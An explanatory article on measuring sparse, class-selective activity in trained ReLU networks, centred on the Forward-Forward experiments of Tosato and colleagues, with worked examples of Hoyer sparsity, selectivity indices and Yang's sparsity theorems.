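# Sparse, Class-Specialised Hidden Activity in Trained ReLU Networks and Its Value for Interpretability

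## What are sparse activity and class specialisation, and how are they measured?

A neural network classifies an input, such as a photograph, by passing numbers through successive layers of simple computing units called neurons. Training adjusts the connections between the neurons until the network's outputs match the labels of many examples. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and nobody decides in advance what their neurons will respond to. In some trained networks, each input activates only a few neurons in a hidden layer, and inputs from different classes, such as images of different handwritten digits, activate different neurons.

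In *Emergent representations in networks trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm*, Tosato, Basile and colleagues (2023) described a clear case of sparse, class-specialised activity in small image classifiers. They trained the classifiers with Forward-Forward, Geoffrey Hinton's layer-by-layer method. For each class, they defined an "ensemble" as the neurons whose average activation for that class is more than twice the average of the layer's other neurons. Such patterns attract people who work on interpretability, the effort to find out what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does, because a neuron that responds only to pictures of sevens seems easy to label "seven".

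Whether the label is justified depends on three properties that are easily confused. Activation sparsity is how few neurons a single input activates. Class selectivity is how unequally a single neuron responds to different classes. Monosemanticity is whether a neuron responds to one feature that a person can understand. A layer can have any one of these without the other two, so each needs its own measurement.

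### A layer as a table of activations

Each neuron in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result z through an activation function. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. A neuron is active on an input if its output is above zero. For each input, a layer of n neurons therefore produces a list of n non-negative numbers, called the activation vector.

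Suppose a researcher records these vectors for thousands of test images in a table with one row per image and one column per neuron. Activation sparsity is a property of the rows. To study class selectivity, the researcher averages the entries in a column separately for each class. This gives the neuron's response profile, which is its mean activation for zeros, ones, twos and so on. Neuroscientists make the same distinction between "population sparseness" and "lifetime sparseness". *Target-dependent routing of sensory information in the olfactory system*, a study of smell, applies one formula across cells for a single odour and across odours for a single cell.

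If a tenth of the table's entries are above zero, the average image activates a tenth of the neurons, and the average neuron is active on a tenth of the images. With ten equally common classes, that tenth could be every image of one class or a random sample from all ten. The layer is equally sparse in both cases, but its neurons are class-selective only in the first. A layer can also be selective without being very sparse. In a network that separates cats from dogs, 500 hidden neurons might respond to all cats and only cats, and the other 500 to all dogs and only dogs. Every neuron would be perfectly selective, but each image would activate half the layer.

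### Hoyer sparsity and the score of an untrained layer

The simplest measure of activation sparsity is the number of active neurons. It suits ReLU layers because their inactive neurons output exactly zero. Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, counted active neurons in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. In their vision model, they replaced the usual smoother activation function with ReLU to make counting easier, and accuracy on a large image dataset fell only from 47.78% to 47.58%. A count treats weak and strong activity the same, so Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, judge it unsuited to most practical settings.

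Tosato and colleagues use a graded score instead, which they take from Hoyer's *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*. For an activation vector x with n entries it is

S(x) = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where the L1 norm ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and the L2 norm ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squares. The ratio of the two norms is 1 when a single neuron is active and √n when all n are equally active. The rest of the formula rescales this range so that S runs from 1 (one active neuron) down to 0 (all equal).

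Four neurons are enough to see it work. Here √n is 2, so the denominator is 1.

- For (1, 0, 0, 0) both norms are 1, and S = 2 − 1 = 1.
- For (1, 1, 0, 0) the L1 norm is 2 and the L2 norm is √2, and S = 2 − 1.41 ≈ 0.59.
- For (1, 1, 1, 1) the L1 norm is 4 and the L2 norm is 2, and S = 2 − 2 = 0.

Multiplying all the activations by ten leaves the Hoyer score unchanged, and faint activity barely lowers it. If one neuron in a layer of 1,000 outputs 1 and the other 999 output 0.001, a count of nonzero outputs includes every neuron, while the Hoyer score is about 0.97. The score also depends on the length of the vector. The vector (1, 0) scores 1, but two copies of it end to end, (1, 0, 1, 0), score 0.59, so Hoyer scores from layers of very different widths are not strictly comparable. Hurley and Rickard list six properties that a sparsity measure ought to have, one of which is that such copying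 leaves the score unchanged. Of the fifteen measures they compared, only the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality, has all six.

A more practical difficulty is that a ReLU layer earns a fairly high score before it has learned anything. Take one input to an untrained layer of 1,000 neurons. The weights are random with mean zero, so the 1,000 weighted sums look like draws from a bell curve centred on zero, with some standard deviation σ. About half of them are negative, and the ReLU silences those neurons. (Li and colleagues observed the same 50% in a language model at the start of training.) For a bell curve cut off in this way, the average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ, and the average squared output is σ²/2. The L1 norm is then about 399σ and the L2 norm about 22.4σ. Their ratio is 17.8, σ cancels, and

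S ≈ (31.6 − 17.8) / (31.6 − 1) ≈ 0.45.

A random layer of 3,072 neurons, the other width that Tosato and colleagues used, scores 0.44. A trained layer that scores 0.45 is no sparser than chance would make it, even though 0.45 looks like the middle of the scale. Tosato and colleagues compute the score for each correctly classified test image, average over the images, and treat anything below 0.5 as non-sparse. They do not derive that cut-off from a random layer, but it is reasonable because it is just above a random layer's score.

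Tosato and colleagues gave their comparison networks the same hidden layers but trained them in the standard way, on the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a classifier for giving the correct class a low probability. The three hidden layers scored 0.32, 0.19 and 0.23 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 0.35, 0.24 and 0.25 on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. All six scores are below the baseline of 0.45, so these layers were denser than random ones. When k neurons are active, the ratio of the norms cannot exceed √k, so an average score of 0.19 in a layer of 1,000 neurons requires an average of at least about 660 active neurons per image.

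### Two measures of class selectivity

For the columns of the table, a common choice is the class selectivity index, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted from indices in neuroscience:

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ is the neuron's highest class mean and m₂ is the average of its means for the other classes. Because ReLU outputs are never negative, the index runs from 0 (the same mean for every class) to 1 (activity for one class only). The index makes sense only for hidden layers. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) excludes the output layer from its analysis because a classifier's output neurons are class-selective by definition.

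Morcos and colleagues warn that the index does not fully measure the information a neuron carries, since a neuron with a little information about every class would score low. A high score can also mislead, because the index averages all the other classes together and so doesn't show whether the remaining activity is spread thinly or concentrated in a second class. Suppose there are ten classes. A neuron that responds mainly to one class, with a mean of 0.9 for that class and 0.1 for each of the rest, has m₁ = 0.9 and m₂ = 0.1, and scores 0.8. A neuron that responds equally to two classes, with a mean of 0.9 for each and 0 for the other eight, also has m₁ = 0.9 and m₂ = 0.9/9 = 0.1, so it gets the same score.

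The ambiguity gets worse as classes are added. If a neuron responds equally to k of C classes and to nothing else, its index is (C − k)/(C + k − 2). With 1,000 classes, a common size for image benchmarks, a neuron that responds equally to ten of them scores 0.98.

The squared-activation share distinguishes such cases. It is a neuron's mean squared activation for one class divided by the sum of its mean squared activations for all classes. If activity is constant within each class, the neuron with activation 0.9 for one class and 0.1 for each of the other nine has a top-class share of 0.81/(0.81 + 9 × 0.01) = 0.9, and the two-class neuron has a share of 0.81/1.62 = 0.5.

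| Response profile over ten classes | Class selectivity index | Squared-activation share of the top class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for one class, 0.1 for the other nine | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 for two classes, 0 for the other eight | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 for five classes, 0 for the other five | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| the same mean for all ten | 0 | 0.10 |

The condition about constant activity matters because squaring gives extra weight to rare, strong responses. Suppose the neuron in the top row reaches its mean of 0.1 for each minor class by firing at 1.0 on a tenth of that class's images and staying silent on the rest. Its index is still 0.8, but its share drops from 0.9 to 0.47.

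In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) use this share, which they call a monosemanticity score, to study networks trained on clustered data. The baseline is the share for a neuron that fires equally for all K clusters, which is 1/K, or 0.04 for the 25 clusters of their main experiment. They match each neuron to a cluster by its weights rather than by its activity. A neuron counts as specialised if its weights align closely enough with one cluster's characteristic directions in the input space, and the share then measures how much of its activity comes from that cluster.

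"Specialised" can mean two different things, depending on whether a study judges a neuron by its weights or by its activity, and the two measures can give different results. In the artificial data, one of the two directions that characterise a cluster varies just as much inside every other cluster, so a neuron aligned with that direction can still fire across the whole dataset.

Both activity measures also use averages within a class, so a poor detector can score well. A neuron that fires strongly on a tenth of the pictures of sevens and on nothing else has an index of 1 and a share of 1, even though it misses 90% of sevens. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compares several selectivity measures on the same neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier, and finds that their results differ, with the class-mean index among those that are misleadingly high. Even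 the most selective neurons missed many images of their supposed object, fired for many images of other things, or both.

### Dead neurons

A dead neuron outputs zero for every input in the dataset. This can happen when its bias becomes so negative, or its weights so unfavourable, that its weighted sum is never positive. The ReLU's slope is zero for negative sums, so the training examples no longer produce any correction to the neuron's weights, and it tends to stay dead.

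Dead neurons raise a layer's sparsity score without making any neuron more selective. The formula is behaving as it should, since one of Hurley and Rickard's six desirable properties of a sparsity measure is that adding zeros to a vector should raise its sparsity. But the higher score can mislead anyone who takes sparsity as a sign of specialisation. If 500 neurons in the random layer of 1,000 die and the rest are unchanged, the Hoyer score rises from 0.45 to 0.62, above the 0.5 cut-off, although the layer has learned nothing about the classes. Scoring only the 500 live neurons brings it back to 0.46.

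Neural activity in the rat auditory cortex is also sparse. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* reports that only a small fraction of neurons responded vigorously to any given tone, even though the neurons were broadly tuned in frequency. This was partly because half of the cells did not respond significantly to any of the sounds, and partly because many responses were brief or weak.

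Checking each neuron's column of activations shows whether dead neurons account for the sparsity. Li and colleagues did this for the first layer of a trained language model, using about 410,000 recorded activation vectors, and found no dead neurons. Even the least active neuron fired on about 0.001% of the inputs, and about 93.5% of the neurons fired on fewer than 10%. The sparsity they had measured therefore came from different neurons firing on different inputs. The class selectivity index is undefined for a dead neuron because its formula gives zero divided by zero. Morcos and colleagues assign such a neuron a score of 0, and Leavitt and Morcos get the same result by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. Under this convention, dead neurons lower a layer's average selectivity but raise its sparsity.

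### From one class to one feature

These numbers don't measure whether a person can understand what a neuron responds to. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one human-understandable feature. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the example of a neuron in a language model that is strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise. They would say that the neuron stands for blue only if changing its activation also shifts the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to several unrelated features, and on their definition changing its activation must also affect the behaviour tied to each feature.

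Class labels only roughly approximate features. A neuron that detects closed loops would respond to zeros, sixes, eights and nines, so its class selectivity index would be modest even though it is monosemantic. A neuron that fires only for sevens might respond to the horizontal bar, the slant of the stem, or either one. Morcos and colleagues note that a class can be seen as a very abstract feature, but they measured selectivity only for classes and leave open whether their results apply to other features.

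Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Superposition is one well-known explanation for polysemantic neurons, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions. But suppose two neurons store two features along two perpendicular directions. If each direction lines up with one neuron, both neurons are monosemantic. If the pair of directions is rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron's value depends on both features, although the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

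Mixed selectivity is a related term from neuroscience. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, researchers coined it for neurons in the prefrontal cortex that encode combinations of variables during a complex task. In the linear form, a neuron's response is the sum of separate contributions, such as those from an object's colour and position. In the nonlinear form, the response depends on the combination and is not such a sum. For example, a neuron may fire for red objects on the left but not for red objects or left-hand objects in general. In an artificial network, the term covers responses to combinations of classes, features or contexts. Such a neuron need not be polysemantic, because the things it combines may be related. For example, a neuron that responds to both coats and pullovers may be responding to long sleeves.

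One-class neurons are appealing because, if every neuron had a single meaning and only a few were active at a time, a person could read the state of a layer as a short list of words. Hoyer noted that encoding data with few active components makes the encoding easy to interpret. Leavitt and Morcos call the "tractable, semantic nature" of selectivity extremely alluring, partly as a warning. Determining whether a network depends on its selective neurons requires experiments on the network itself.

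In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue that finding some feature-selective neurons is weak evidence unless one knows how many would turn up by chance. Abedsoltan and colleagues checked this for their weight-based measure by randomising the directions of the neurons' weights. Effectively none of the randomised neurons passed the threshold for specialisation, compared with about 16% of the active neurons in their trained ReLU network.

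## What did the Forward-Forward experiments find?

Most neural networks learn by backpropagation. After each prediction, a loss function measures the error, and the algorithm works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. There is no convincing evidence that the cortex sends error signals backwards in this way. Backpropagation requires exact knowledge of every computation in the network, which low-power analog hardware may not provide. Hinton's *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* proposed a method with no backward pass.

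### Training with right and wrong labels

MNIST images have a black border, so Hinton uses the first ten pixels to hold a label. He switches on one of the ten, and its position indicates the digit. Training uses two copies of each image. For a picture of a seven, the positive copy carries the correct label, 7, and the negative copy carries a wrong one, such as 3.

Each hidden layer processes both copies. Its goodness on a copy is a measure of its total activity, usually the sum of the squared activations. Training changes the layer's weights to raise goodness on the positive copy and lower it on the negative copy. Hinton compares goodness with a fixed threshold. Tosato and colleagues compare the two copies with each other, using the loss

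loss = log(1 + exp(G_neg − G_pos))

where G_pos and G_neg are the layer's goodness on the positive and negative copies. If the two are equal, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the positive copy leads by 5, the loss is about 0.007, and if the negative copy leads by 5, it is about 5.007. Only the difference matters, so the loss does not require the negative copy to leave the layer silent.

In Forward-Forward training, each layer minimises its own loss and receives no corrections from later layers. If the first layer is more active on positive copies, the second can separate the copies by the first layer's overall activity, without learning anything new. To prevent this, Hinton divides each activation vector by its length before passing it on, which removes the overall level of activity but keeps the pattern. For example, a layer with activations (3, 4, 0) has a goodness of 25 and a length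 of 5, so the next layer receives (0.6, 0.8, 0).

A network trained this way needs no output layer. To classify a new picture, Hinton runs it through the network once with each of the ten labels, adds up the goodness of all hidden layers except the first for each label, and chooses the label with the highest total. A faster method runs the picture once with all ten label pixels set to a neutral value of 0.1 and feeds the hidden activity to a separately trained classifier, but Hinton found this works less well.

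Hinton's network, which had four hidden layers of 2,000 ReLU neurons each, misclassified 1.36% of the MNIST test digits after 60 passes through the training data. Backpropagation reaches similar accuracy in about 20 passes.

### Three ways to train a network

Tosato and colleagues used this method to test whether sparse activity comes from the layer-by-layer learning or from the goodness objective. They used four datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The hidden layers had 1,000 neurons for the grey-scale pictures and 3,072 for the colour ones. They trained three models, each ten times. The study first appeared in May 2023, and the final version came out in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

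| Model | Input | Objective | How the weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FF | picture with a label in it | goodness | each layer on its own |
| BP/FF | picture with a label in it | goodness | backpropagation through all layers |
| BP | picture alone | cross-entropy | backpropagation through all layers |

In the first hidden layer on MNIST, the average Hoyer sparsity was 0.92 for FF, 0.90 for BP/FF and 0.32 for BP. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, about 12 equally active neurons, with the rest silent, would score 0.92, about 16 would score 0.90, and about 476 would score 0.32. Real activity is uneven, so the FF and BP/FF layers may have more active neurons, but most of the activity must sit in a small group. The FF and BP/FF scores are far above the 0.45 of an untrained layer, so the silencing effect of the ReLU cannot explain them.

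FF and BP/FF share an objective, but FF learns locally and BP/FF uses backpropagation. Their first layers are almost equally sparse, so local learning is not necessary for sparse activity. However, the third BP/FF layer on MNIST is dense by the study's own cut-off of 0.5. The final abstract accordingly states that the sparse pattern "can emerge" under backpropagation on the Forward-Forward objective but "does not typically arise" under standard backpropagation.

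Brenig and Timofte (2023), in *A Study of Forward-Forward Algorithm for Self-Supervised Learning*, found a related effect of the objective, on how useful layers are rather than how sparse they are. In an ordinary network, the last hidden layer is almost always the best one for classification. In Forward-Forward networks, an earlier layer can be better, depending on the task, and combining the last three layers slightly improved accuracy. Networks trained by backpropagation on a goodness loss showed the same effect, so this effect of the objective, too, occurs without local learning.

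The step from BP/FF to BP is harder to interpret because it changes more than the loss. BP has to work out the class from the picture, whereas the other two models receive a proposed answer along with it and have to judge whether the two match. The contrast between 0.90 and 0.32 could come from the loss, from the label in the input, or from both. (Tosato and colleagues also trained an L1-regularised baseline, which addresses the separate question of whether a direct penalty can produce sparsity.)

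### How much does the ensemble rule show?

To see whether different classes activate different neurons, Tosato and colleagues identified an ensemble for each class, consisting of the neurons that were more than twice as active on that class as the layer's other neurons were on average. The ensembles contained about 1% to 21% of a layer's neurons. The October 2023 abstract described them as having an "extremely low number of active units", but "extremely" had been removed by March 2025.

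The rule compares a neuron's response to one class with the responses of the other neurons in its layer, not with its own responses to other classes. If a neuron outputs 1 for every image while the rest of the layer averages 0.1 on every class, the rule includes it in all ten ensembles, although its class selectivity index is 0. The rule can also exclude a selective neuron. In the same layer, a neuron that averages 0.15 on sevens and outputs 0 for every other digit has an index of 1, but it is in no ensemble because its average is below the required 0.2.

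In the third layer on MNIST, Tosato and colleagues found neurons of the first kind, which are active but do not discriminate between classes. Hinton describes a training rule that would work against them, called peer normalisation, which pushes each neuron's average activity towards the average of its layer so that no neuron is extremely active or permanently off. However, a neuron could satisfy this rule while firing equally for every class.

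Some neurons in an untrained layer also pass the test. The layer's average output is about 0.40 standard deviations of the weighted sums, which puts the ensemble threshold at about 0.80 standard deviations. About 21% of a bell curve lies above that, so ensembles would contain about 21% of the neurons if all the images in a class were identical. Real images vary, which evens out the class averages and makes the ensembles smaller. If half of the variance in the weighted sums comes from what the images of a class have in common, about 15% of the neurons still pass. Finding an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that training has produced specialisation. Random weights could produce an ensemble of 21% of the neurons, but they are much less likely to produce one of 1%.

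In the first layer on MNIST, no neuron belonged to more than one ensemble. This lack of overlap is more informative than the existence of the ensembles, because chance would rarely produce it even with very small groups. Ten groups of 10 neurons drawn at random from a layer of 1,000 would have about four or five shared neurons, since there are 45 pairs of groups and each pair shares 0.1 neurons on average. Larger groups would share many more. The lack of overlap also rules out neurons that are strongly active for every digit, since they would belong to all ten ensembles.

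A neuron that belongs to only one ensemble can still be weakly selective. For example, if the other neurons average 0.1 on every class, a neuron that averages 0.21 for sevens and 0.19 for each other digit belongs only to the ensemble for sevens, but its class selectivity index is 0.05. Such borderline cases are probably rare among the most active neurons in a layer where a dozen neurons carry most of the activity on each image, but confirming this requires each neuron's full response profile.

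On FashionMNIST, the ensembles of similar classes shared neurons. A neuron shared by coats and pullovers may respond to their long sleeves, or it may respond to the two garments for unrelated reasons. The ensemble data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. That would require changing the sleeves while keeping the rest of the garment the same.

### Are the neurons reading the label?

A more basic doubt is that a neuron could fire for all the sevens and nothing else by responding to one pixel of the label written into each image. In the example activity that opens the paper by Tosato and colleagues, the images carry their true labels, so every seven has the same label pixel switched on and no other digit does.

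Three idealised neurons illustrate the difficulty. A label reader fires whenever the label is 7, a picture detector fires whenever the picture shows a seven, and a match detector fires only when both are true.

| Neuron | Seven labelled 7 | Three labelled 3 | Seven labelled 3 | Three labelled 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label reader | fires | silent | silent | fires |
| Picture detector | fires | silent | fires | silent |
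| Match detector | fires | silent | silent | silent |

With true labels, a researcher sees only the first two kinds of input, and the three neurons behave identically on both. All three have a perfect class selectivity index and would belong to the same ensemble, so a researcher needs wrong labels to tell them apart.

The training objective makes it unlikely that a neuron will respond only to the label. If the classes are equally common and the wrong labels are random, a label such as 7 appears on as many negative copies as positive ones. A neuron that responded only to the label would then add as much to G_neg as to G_pos on average, so it would not help lower the loss.

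Neurons that respond only to the picture do not help either. Both copies show the same picture, so such a neuron adds the same amount to G_pos and G_neg, and the two contributions cancel. In FF, layers get no training signal from later layers, so the objective favours neurons that respond to a match between picture and label. In BP/FF, backpropagation can also strengthen an early neuron that responds only to the picture, if it helps a later layer compare the picture with the label.

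*Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Terres-Escudero, Del Ser and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on the missing two columns. They note that the same picture produces different activity depending on the label written into the input. In the original formulation with ReLU neurons, training compresses the activity for wrongly labelled inputs into a small cluster near zero, which is what match detectors would produce. With noisy inputs or neurons whose activity has an upper limit, wrongly labelled inputs keep some activity and form a separate cluster for each pair of true class and written label, so the activity carries information about both.

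A match detector does use the picture, but it may use much less of the picture than its response profile suggests. Consider a neuron whose weighted sum is

z = 3 × (1 if the label is 7, otherwise 0) + e − 3

where e is +1 for pictures of fours, sevens and nines and −1 for all other digits. When every picture carries its true label, z is 1 for sevens and negative for the rest, so the neuron fires only for sevens. Its selectivity is perfect, but the part that depends on the picture cannot distinguish a seven from a nine. A nine labelled 7 would make it fire just as strongly.

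Training would still favour this neuron because it fires on more positive copies than negative ones. It fires on all the correctly labelled sevens, which are a tenth of the positive copies, but only on the fours and nines labelled 7 among the negative copies, which are about 2% of them. Calling it a "seven neuron" because of its response profile would overstate what it has learned about the shape of a seven.

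The shared FashionMNIST neurons are some evidence that the pictures matter in practice. Each label switches on a different pixel, so the label for coats is no closer to the label for pullovers than to the label for sandals. If similar garments tend to share neurons, the similarity has to come from the pictures.

Tosato and colleagues also tested the hidden layers without label pixels, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the class from a layer's activity. With no label in the input, a probe can succeed only if the activity carries information about the picture. Hinton's fast classification method relies on the same kind of information, since its neutral label favours no class.

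This answers the extreme version of the doubt, that the layers merely copy the label, but it doesn't show whether the neurons in the seven ensemble are the ones that carry the information. A probe takes a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer, so it can work well even if no single neuron is selective. In the example above, removing the label would silence the supposed seven neuron on every picture, but a probe could still identify sevens from other neurons. A direct test would record the neurons' activity for every image with each of the ten labels and with no label, then check whether the same neurons respond to the same classes in every case.

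Hinton also trained a version without labels in the images. The positive inputs were ordinary digits, and each negative input combined large patches of two different digits. A classifier trained afterwards on the last three of four hidden layers misclassified 1.37% of test digits. Because the images contained no labels, any class-specific ensembles in the hidden layers would have to come from the shapes of the digits.

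### Classes that the network has never seen

In another experiment, Tosato and colleagues left classes out of training and then showed the network images from them. The held-out classes also had ensembles, which suggests that the layers can respond to a new kind of image in an organised way by reusing what they learned from the other classes.

How far this answers the doubt about labels depends on which label accompanies the new images. If the label never appeared in training, its pixel was always zero, so the weights on that pixel were never corrected and kept their random starting values. The pixel then adds a small random amount to each neuron's input, but the network has not learned any link between that label and the picture, so most of the pattern has to come from the picture. A neutral label also favours no particular class. A familiar class's label is more of a problem because it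 could activate that class's match detectors if the pictures are similar enough. If the held-out class's own label had been used as a wrong label during training, the network would have learned to suppress activity when that label was present.

Even in the most favourable case, the test shows only that pictures can produce an ensemble without a familiar label, not that the ensembles for familiar classes would still appear if their labels were removed. The network might respond to new classes through general shape features but to familiar ones mainly through matches between shape and label.

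The ensemble rule also doesn't measure how strongly the network responds. Terres-Escudero and colleagues describe Forward-Forward networks as almost dormant on inputs unlike the training data. This is compatible with the result for held-out classes, because the ensemble rule and the Hoyer score don't depend on overall scale. If an unfamiliar picture produces the same pattern as a familiar one at a hundredth of the strength, the two have the same ensemble and sparsity score, but the unfamiliar picture's goodness is 10,000 times lower. For this reason, and because an untrained layer also has ensembles, the presence of an ensemble for an unseen class is a modest finding. It would be a stronger finding if the ensemble were small, distinct from those of other classes and active on most images of the new class.

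### The comparison with the cortex

Tosato and colleagues compare their results with sensory areas of the cortex, where neuroscientists have observed groups of neurons, called ensembles, that are active together. Some researchers regard ensembles as the functional building blocks of perception and action. The activity is similar, but this is weak evidence that the cortex learns as Forward-Forward networks do, because BP/FF produces similar sparse activity in its first layer and learns by backpropagation, whose biological realism is in doubt. Animals in sensory experiments also don't normally receive a label as part of each stimulus, so the version of Forward-Forward without labels would be a closer comparison.

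### Later Forward-Forward networks

Terres-Escudero and colleagues extended the method to spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief all-or-nothing pulses instead of continuous values. They started from the sparse, specialised activity that Tosato and colleagues reported, and cited a 2023 study by Yang that describes the same pattern. Their simpler networks had two layers of 1,400 neurons. They also replaced the ten label pixels with a random string of 100 zeros and ones for each class, attached to the end of the image data.

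One method was designed to recognise inputs that do not belong to the training data. It stores examples of the first layer's activity for every combination of true class and written label, which gives 100 sets for a ten-class dataset. It then runs each new image with every label and measures how far the resulting activity is from the stored examples. A large distance marks the image as unfamiliar. The method outperformed earlier ones for spiking networks on datasets including Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets.

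Unfamiliar images produce almost no activity, which caused a problem for the distance measure. The stored examples of a class can be so spread out that a familiar image has no close neighbour, while an unfamiliar image with almost no activity lies nearer to the set. Distance alone would then rate the unfamiliar image as the more familiar of the two, so Terres-Escudero and colleagues added a separate rule for activity close to zero.

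Their success is evidence that the activity separates classes, but only weak evidence about how individual neurons respond. In a second set of networks, which first extract features with ResNet18, a standard image model, they measured straight-line distance. Rotating the activity vectors would mix the neurons' responses but leave those distances unchanged, so a layer can have well-separated class clusters without any neuron that responds to only one class.

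The experiments also produced pictures meant to explain why an image looks unfamiliar. A second network learns to turn hidden activity back into an image. The method searches for activity that is typical of a chosen class but still decodes to an image close to the original, then displays the difference between the decoded image and the original. This can reveal a missing stroke or a stray mark. The explanation again comes from the activity of the whole layer and doesn't require knowing what any one neuron responds to.

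In *Training convolutional neural networks with the Forward–Forward Algorithm* (2023), Scodellaro, Kulkarni and colleagues applied the method to convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Ten label pixels in a corner are useless in these networks, because a filter applied to the middle of the image doesn't cover them. The researchers therefore spread the label over the whole image. In one version, they added a different pattern of grey waves for each class. In the other, they altered the shapes in the image with a different set of transformations for each class.

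They introduced the second version partly because a network might use simple label patterns as a shortcut for telling positive images from negative ones. They report that the shape-based labels prevented this on datasets with more complex and finer features. How the label is added to the image can therefore affect what the network learns from the picture, and findings from MNIST with ten label pixels may not carry over to other labelling schemes.

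Scodellaro and colleagues then used class activation maps, which highlight the image regions that contribute to a prediction, and found that the layers relied on meaningful and complementary features. These maps are better evidence of what the layers use in the image than a response profile recorded with true labels, because they indicate where the useful information lies. They do not measure how many neurons are active or whether each one responds to a single class.

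## Why does the Forward-Forward objective make activity sparse?

A layer can have high goodness without sparse activity. The activation vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have a goodness of 4, but their Hoyer scores are 1 and 0 respectively. Explaining why Forward-Forward layers become sparse therefore requires looking at how training changes the weights.

### What one update does to a layer

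Consider a ReLU layer without biases, and suppose for now that training only lowers goodness. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers total goodness fastest. If every input has length 1, the weighted sum of neuron j on an input x changes by

Δz_j(x) = −2η × Σₖ h_j(xₖ) cos(xₖ, x)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and h_j(xₖ) is the neuron's activation on the k-th input in the batch. The cosine measures how similar that input is to x, and equals 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. How much each neuron loses therefore depends on its activity on similar inputs.

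If the batch contains only x, every active neuron's activation shrinks by the same fraction, so the Hoyer score stays the same. If the batch also contains other inputs, a neuron that responds weakly to x but strongly to a similar input loses a large part of its response to x. If its weighted sum drops below zero, the neuron outputs zero for x.

Take three neurons and two inputs, A and B, whose cosine is 0.5. The activations are (1.0, 0.5, 0.2) on A and (0.2, 0.5, 1.0) on B, and 2η is 0.2. On input A, the neurons lose

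- 0.2 × (1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.22
- 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.15
- 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0) = 0.14

The three activations fall by 22%, 30% and 70%, to 0.78, 0.35 and 0.06, so the weakest neuron loses the largest share of its activation. The L1 norm falls from 1.70 to 1.19 and the L2 norm from 1.14 to 0.86, which raises the Hoyer score from 0.32 to 0.47. A second update of the same kind would push the third neuron's weighted sum to −0.03. The ReLU would turn this into zero, and the score would reach 0.59.

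### Yang's two theorems

*A theory for the sparsity emerged in the Forward Forward algorithm* (Yang, 2023) derives the conditions under which an update makes the activity on a given input sparser. The Hoyer score rises when the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm falls, which happens whenever the L1 norm shrinks by a larger percentage than the L2 norm. In the example, the L1 norm fell by 30% and the L2 norm by about 25%.

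The proof concerns a ReLU layer with no biases. Yang assumes that the layer is extremely wide, the learning rate shrinks in proportion to the width, every input has length 1, the initial weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution, and no weighted sum is exactly zero. Under these assumptions, a single step is too small to switch any neuron on or off, so Yang can calculate the change in each norm from the neurons that are already active.

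The first theorem covers an update that lowers goodness on the whole batch. Let h be the activation vector for input x, and let gₖ be the activation vector for input xₖ after setting to zero every neuron that is silent on x. The activity on x becomes sparser if

‖h‖₁ / ‖h‖₂ < Σₖ ‖gₖ‖₁ cos(xₖ, x) / Σₖ ‖gₖ‖₂ cos(gₖ, h) cos(xₖ, x)

The sum in the numerator on the right is proportional to the decrease in the L1 norm, and the sum in the denominator is proportional to the decrease in the L2 norm. For input A in the example, the left side is 1.50 and the right side is 1.79, so the condition holds.

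The first theorem also implies that if lowering goodness would make the activity on an input sparser, raising goodness would make it denser. Forward-Forward training raises goodness on positive copies, yet the activity on them also becomes sparse, so the theorem cannot fully explain the sparsity.

The second theorem therefore covers both kinds of input at once. Yang's loss is the total goodness of the negative inputs minus that of the positive ones. Each neuron gains in proportion to its activity on similar positive inputs and loses in proportion to its activity on similar negative inputs. The activity on an input of either kind becomes sparser if

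‖h‖₂ (A₊ − A₋) < ‖h‖₁ (B₊ − B₋)

A₊ and B₊ are the upper and lower sums from the first theorem, taken over the positive inputs, and A₋ and B₋ are the same sums over the negative inputs. The percentage change in the L1 norm must be lower than that in the L2 norm.

This condition can easily fail. In the last row of the table, the same three neurons receive a Forward-Forward update with A as the positive input and B as the negative one.

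| Update | Activations on A | Hoyer score on A | Activations on B | Hoyer score on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.0, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.32 | (0.2, 0.5, 1.0) | 0.32 |
| Lower goodness on both | (0.78, 0.35, 0.06) | 0.47 | (0.06, 0.35, 0.78) | 0.47 |
| Raise goodness on A, lower it on B | (1.18, 0.55, 0.14) | 0.42 | (0.26, 0.45, 0.82) | 0.21 |

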